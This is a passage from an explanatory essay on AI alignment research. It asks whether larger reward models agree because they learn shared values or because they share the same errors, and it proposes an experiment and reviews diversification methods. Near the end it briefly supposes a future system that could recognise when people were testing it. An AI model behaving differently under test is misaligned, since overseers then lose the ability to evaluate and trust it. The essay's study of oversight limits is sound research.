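|---|---|---|
| Unclear human concepts | People haven't settled whether suffering depends on intensity or distress | People making up or changing their minds |
| Conflicting instructions | One rule tells models to relieve distress, and another forbids hiding signs of injury | Clearer rules about which instruction comes first |
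| Different learned priorities | Both models understand the rules, but one gives more weight to comfort and the other to safety | Training on examples that show the intended balance |

The first row also covers disagreement between people who have settled on opposite views. Better concepts and more data can't remove that disagreement, though they may help a model describe it more accurately. The other two kinds of disagreement could shrink without anyone changing their values. Developers can rewrite a specification when they find a contradiction, and they can add examples where models weigh its principles differently.

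The causes of disagreement overlap. A specification may be unclear because the people who wrote it disagreed, and an unclear specification leaves more room for models to learn different priorities. But clear, shared instructions wouldn't guarantee agreement, since reward models trained on identical preferences can still give their highest scores to different answers.

Greater capability could affect each cause differently. A more capable model may detect that two instructions conflict and request clarification about which comes first, but it can't follow both if they contradict each other. It may need fewer examples to learn the intended priorities. It may also identify more of the cases that divide people, because it can draw finer distinctions. If capable models all gave the same answer to a question that divides people evenly, the most likely explanation would be that they had all learned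 to take one side.

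## What evidence would decide between the two views?

If larger reward models agreed more about novel plans, that could support the optimistic view, but it could also mean that the models had all learned the same mistake. In that case, an ambiguity detector that relies on their disagreement would stop flagging the plans that most needed a human's judgement.

To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure errors as well as disagreement. Suppose two models judge each plan good or bad, with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and disagree on a share *d* of plans. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of plans on which both are wrong is

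(*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *d*) / 2.

If two models are each wrong about 30% of plans and disagree about 20%, they are both wrong about another 20%. If their disagreement fell to 6% while their error rates stayed the same, they would both be wrong about 27%.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for finding shared errors because their answers are known. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are after adjusting for accuracy, since accurate models would otherwise look alike just because they are usually right. Their measure, *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA), corrects for chance with the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but uses the models' probabilities.

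Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the figure for two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *k* options, chance agreement is

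*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

On multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that are 90% accurate and agree 90% of the time have a CAPA of 0.46. Two models that are 50% accurate have about the same CAPA if they agree only 65% of the time.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from a public leaderboard, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, because a company may train its models on each other's outputs. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among instruction-trained models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

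*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. The paper's regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate.

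Some of this similarity may come from the multiple-choice format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces much of an apparent pattern of shared errors on 500 questions to a preference for certain answer letters, and little of the pattern remained when the options were rotated. But errors are also correlated in tests without answer letters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, measured with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases.

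Shared errors can make a vote among models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems, from a set of 198 science problems, on which four models agreed on a wrong answer. It counts four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, but the answer key gave it per gram. Comparing the models' answers did not reveal the error because they had all followed the same convention.

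The trend has exceptions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday problems with a misleading detail. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models.

### Does shared error fall more slowly than disagreement?

The worry about ambiguity detectors would be most serious if disagreement shrank quickly as models got larger but shared error didn't. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found the reverse in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, which tested models on predicting the next word or character of a text.

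Averaging several models' predictions usually gives a better prediction than a typical model makes alone. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that, for one standard way of averaging, this improvement exactly equals a measure of how much the models disagree. Measuring disagreement can't detect the avoidable error that remains after averaging.

The models' disagreement and the rest of their avoidable error both shrank as a power of the number of parameters. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in parameters cut disagreement by about 31% and the rest by about 42%, so disagreement revealed a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models.

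This is encouraging, but it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model, and some plausible estimates make the growth small. It is also compatible with the results of Goel and colleagues, because larger models can make fewer mistakes in total while their remaining mistakes become more alike.

None of these studies tests values directly. Training gives a language model the correct next word after every prediction, but preference data contain no judgments of novel plans. An error about values could persist in every model because nothing in training corrects it.

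### A more decisive experiment

The T5 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues already had five pretrainings at each of three sizes. But the models were small, all learned from the same collection of text, and mostly judged ordinary summaries and replies. A better test would go as follows:

1. **Fix the preference data.** Every reward model learns from the same comparisons. The designers hold some features constant, so that, for example, every smiling figure is a living person who feels happy. They then know which plans are novel.
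2. **Pretrain the base models.** At each of four sizes, they train five models from scratch on separate collections of text, for 20 base models in all.
3. **Train the reward models.** They use the same comparisons and settings for each base model, then repeat the training with a few random seeds to see how much difference chance makes at this stage.
4. **Score two fixed sets of plans.** One set resembles the preference data and the other changes the features that those data held constant.
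5. **Search for high scores.** A separate model writes 10,000 plans. Each reward model picks its favourite, and the other four of the same size score that plan.
6. **Ask people to judge a sample.** The sample has to include plans on which all five reward models agree, because only these can reveal shared errors.

Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference comparisons to remove most of one inherited difference. Researchers could also vary the number of comparisons to see whether larger models need fewer to reach agreement.

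Separate pretraining is expensive but hard to replace. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two AI judges built on the same base model with different training seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied models that shared the first part of their pretraining and then continued separately. Their results imply that models that separate halfway through pretraining would disagree about 63% less than fully separate models.

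Five base models of the same size form ten pairs, but these are not ten independent results, because one model with unusual pretraining could raise the disagreement in all four pairs that include it.

Comparing the models in pairs also can't show how often they are all wrong together, a point that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) credits to concurrent work by Chen. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. The designers should therefore also report how often all five reward models are wrong about the same plan.

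### Why people have to judge the sample

Using another AI system as the judge would bring back the problem. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer correct.

People would need enough time to work out what each plan would do, rather than rely on a summary that might repeat a reward model's mistake. Several people should judge each plan separately, since their disagreement limits how far the models' disagreement could sensibly fall.

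The sample has to be fairly large. If all five models are wrong about 2% of the plans they agree on, a random sample of 50 agreed plans has a 36% chance of containing no such error. With a sample of 300, that chance falls to 0.2%.

### What each view predicts

Both views predict close agreement on familiar plans at every model size, so this measurement mainly checks that the reward models learned the preferences. On novel plans, the optimistic view predicts that disagreement and errors both fall as models grow, while the opposing view predicts that disagreement stays high or rises.

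The two views' predictions should differ most for plans found by searching. If the optimistic view is right, the other reward models will rate a chosen plan almost as highly as the model used to pick it does. If the opposing view is right, their ratings will fall further below that model's as the models grow and the search covers more plans.

The table shows three possible results for the largest models on novel plans. The figures are made up and build on the earlier example, in which the smallest models each misjudge 30% of plans and disagree with each other on 20%.

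| Result for the largest models | Each model is wrong | Two models disagree | Both are wrong | View that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement falls and accuracy rises | 10% | 4% | 8% | Optimistic view |
| Disagreement falls but accuracy does not | 30% | 6% | 27% | Neither; the models share an error |
| Disagreement persists or grows | 25% | 30% | 10% | Opposing view |

We would expect the middle result if all the larger models learned the labelling-process hypothesis. That result would undermine the optimistic conclusion even though the models' verdicts had converged.

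Even the best result has a drawback for an ambiguity detector. At the smallest size, the detector would catch a third of each model's errors, because the other model disagrees in those cases. In the first row of the table, it would catch only a fifth. In the last row, it would catch three-fifths, but it would have to trigger questions about 30% of plans.

The results could also be mixed, with disagreement falling on the fixed set of novel plans but rising on plans found by searching. In the earlier toy model, this would mean that better concepts had settled whether many features matter, while the search had found plans that changed more features. Each view would then be right about a different use of the same models. A system that only judges plans written by people would become safer to rely on, but one that searches for its own plans might not.

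### What could distort the results

**Shared web data.** Two collections of web text can have no page in common but still contain the same news stories, arguments and popular mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists shared web data among the possible reasons that models from different companies make similar forecasting errors. Researchers could train models on collections with varying amounts of overlap, including some from different languages or periods. If agreement between the models dropped sharply as the overlap fell, that agreement would probably reflect shared sources more than concepts that any learner would find. But models trained on very different collections would also know different things, which could create disagreement unrelated to values.

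Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a process called *distillation*. This can make two models agree even if they would have learned different values on their own. Outsiders can't always tell when it has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), Kuai and colleagues found that shared data, distillation and similar alignment training create hidden dependence between model families.

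Choosing models from different companies does not reliably produce independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Researchers testing the two views would do better to train every model themselves on text written before chatbots became common.

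Two reward models that agree about every comparison can have different offsets, so they may seem to disagree if positive scores count as "good". Comparing rankings avoids this problem, but it also counts disagreements over plans that are nearly equal. The human judges could mark pairs where one plan is clearly better, and researchers could report those pairs separately.

A plan unlike any in the preference data may still appear in the pretraining text. A larger model may have learned more from that text, including what people think of the plan. This would be a real advantage, but it wouldn't show how the model handles plans that nobody has discussed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested existing models on web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the models' training data. An experiment on values could likewise use newly written plans and check the pretraining text for similar ones.

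A fixed test also becomes easier as models grow, while the plans available to them may become stranger. The fixed set shows only whether better concepts help when the plans stay the same. The search in step 5 uses the same generator for every model size, so it doesn't measure the effect of new options either. Measuring that would require another search in which the model that writes the plans also grows.

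### Looking for disagreement on purpose

Five reward models trained in the ordinary way may all learn the same reading, even if other plausible ones also fit the data.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term *Rashomon set* for all the models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Changing the random seed may produce different models from this set, but some methods search for them directly.

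Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed one such method, called *DivDis*. They give the example of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to recognise the animals or the backgrounds, and either rule would fit perfectly. Ordinary training chooses one. DivDis looks for both in two stages:

1. **Diversify.** A single network has two or more heads, each of which must label the training pictures correctly. Training also makes the heads' answers as independent as possible on a separate set of unlabelled pictures, including some of cows on sand.
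2. **Disambiguate.** A person labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets most of them right.

Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the unlabelled pictures could still be using the same feature. When the answers are independent, knowing that one head labels a picture "cow" gives no information about the other head's label.

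One test of DivDis used photographs of birds in which every training waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Each method was scored by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Averaging two ordinarily trained networks gave 34.8%. Using the second stage of DivDis to choose between two such networks raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned a rule that worked well. The full method reached 82.4%.

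A similar search could help with value learning. One head might learn the welfare rule and another the appearance rule, and a person could choose between them by judging the warehouse of puppets. Nobody would have to label the warehouse in advance, but the unlabelled plans would have to include a similar case. If happy feelings and happy faces occurred together in every plan, the method couldn't separate the two rules.

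Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that using the wrong mix of unlabelled data for a method lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. DivDis worked best when two competing features gave the same answer on half of the unlabelled cases, while a related method worked best when they never gave the same answer.

The search also depended on the network's design and pretraining. Using the second-best combination instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. Looking for more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues point out that if the first stage misses the right rule, no amount of labelling in the second stage can recover it.

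Later versions exist for larger systems. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses one network with many heads to adapt large pretrained models to what a user wants, since different users have conflicting preferences. *CoinRun* (2023) describes correcting an agent's goals with a diversification method, but the algorithm is proprietary, so the claimed success is hard to check.

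### How costly is it to disagree?

The experiment could also search for rules that fit the data but disagree about an unlabelled plan. This would test plausible hypotheses that ordinary training runs miss. But such a rule always exists, so finding one would prove little.

A more useful test would be to train a second reward-model head to match the preferences while differing from the first on novel plans, then measure how much worse it predicts held-out comparisons. Researchers could also check whether people find the second head's judgments understandable. On the optimistic view, plausible alternatives become harder to find as models grow, so forcing the heads to disagree should reduce accuracy more. On the opposing view, the loss of accuracy should stay small or shrink.

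Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a related test in language modelling by rewarding models for making different predictions. Disagreement rose at every model size, but each model's own predictions got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of averaging them. The test used ordinary text, where a correct answer limits how far a good model can depart from the others. The preference data impose no such limit on novel plans, so rewarding disagreement there could harm each model's predictions much less.

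### What tests cannot show about far more capable systems

If people checked 300 randomly chosen plans on which all five models agreed and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. That conclusion would apply only to plans from the same source, so it would not cover a plan that a later system finds with abilities none of the tested models had.

Tests can distinguish two goals only in situations where the goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that if no such situation is available before deployment, developers may need other assumptions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) notes that which goal training will produce cannot be predicted just from the fact that both fit the training data.

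A trend across several model sizes provides some evidence about larger models, but more than one curve may fit it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended their results in two ways. One assumed that total avoidable error follows a power law, and the other assumed separate power laws for disagreement and for the error that remains after averaging. Both fitted the available data about equally well, and the first showed no obvious problem in the measured range. But for much larger models, it predicts that disagreement will eventually account for more than 100% of the avoidable error, which is impossible.

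Researchers could partly guard against this by predicting the largest model's result before training it. A correct prediction would support the trend for models somewhat larger than those already tested, but would be much weaker evidence about a system that could search far more widely or recognise when people were testing it.

Human judgement limits the test too. People can check a plan for a pain clinic, but may be unable to tell whether a plan for an unfamiliar technology would harm anyone. If the judges skip plans they can't assess, the measured accuracy will cover only the plans they understand. If they guess, reward models that learned to predict human approval may appear more accurate than those that learned what people value.
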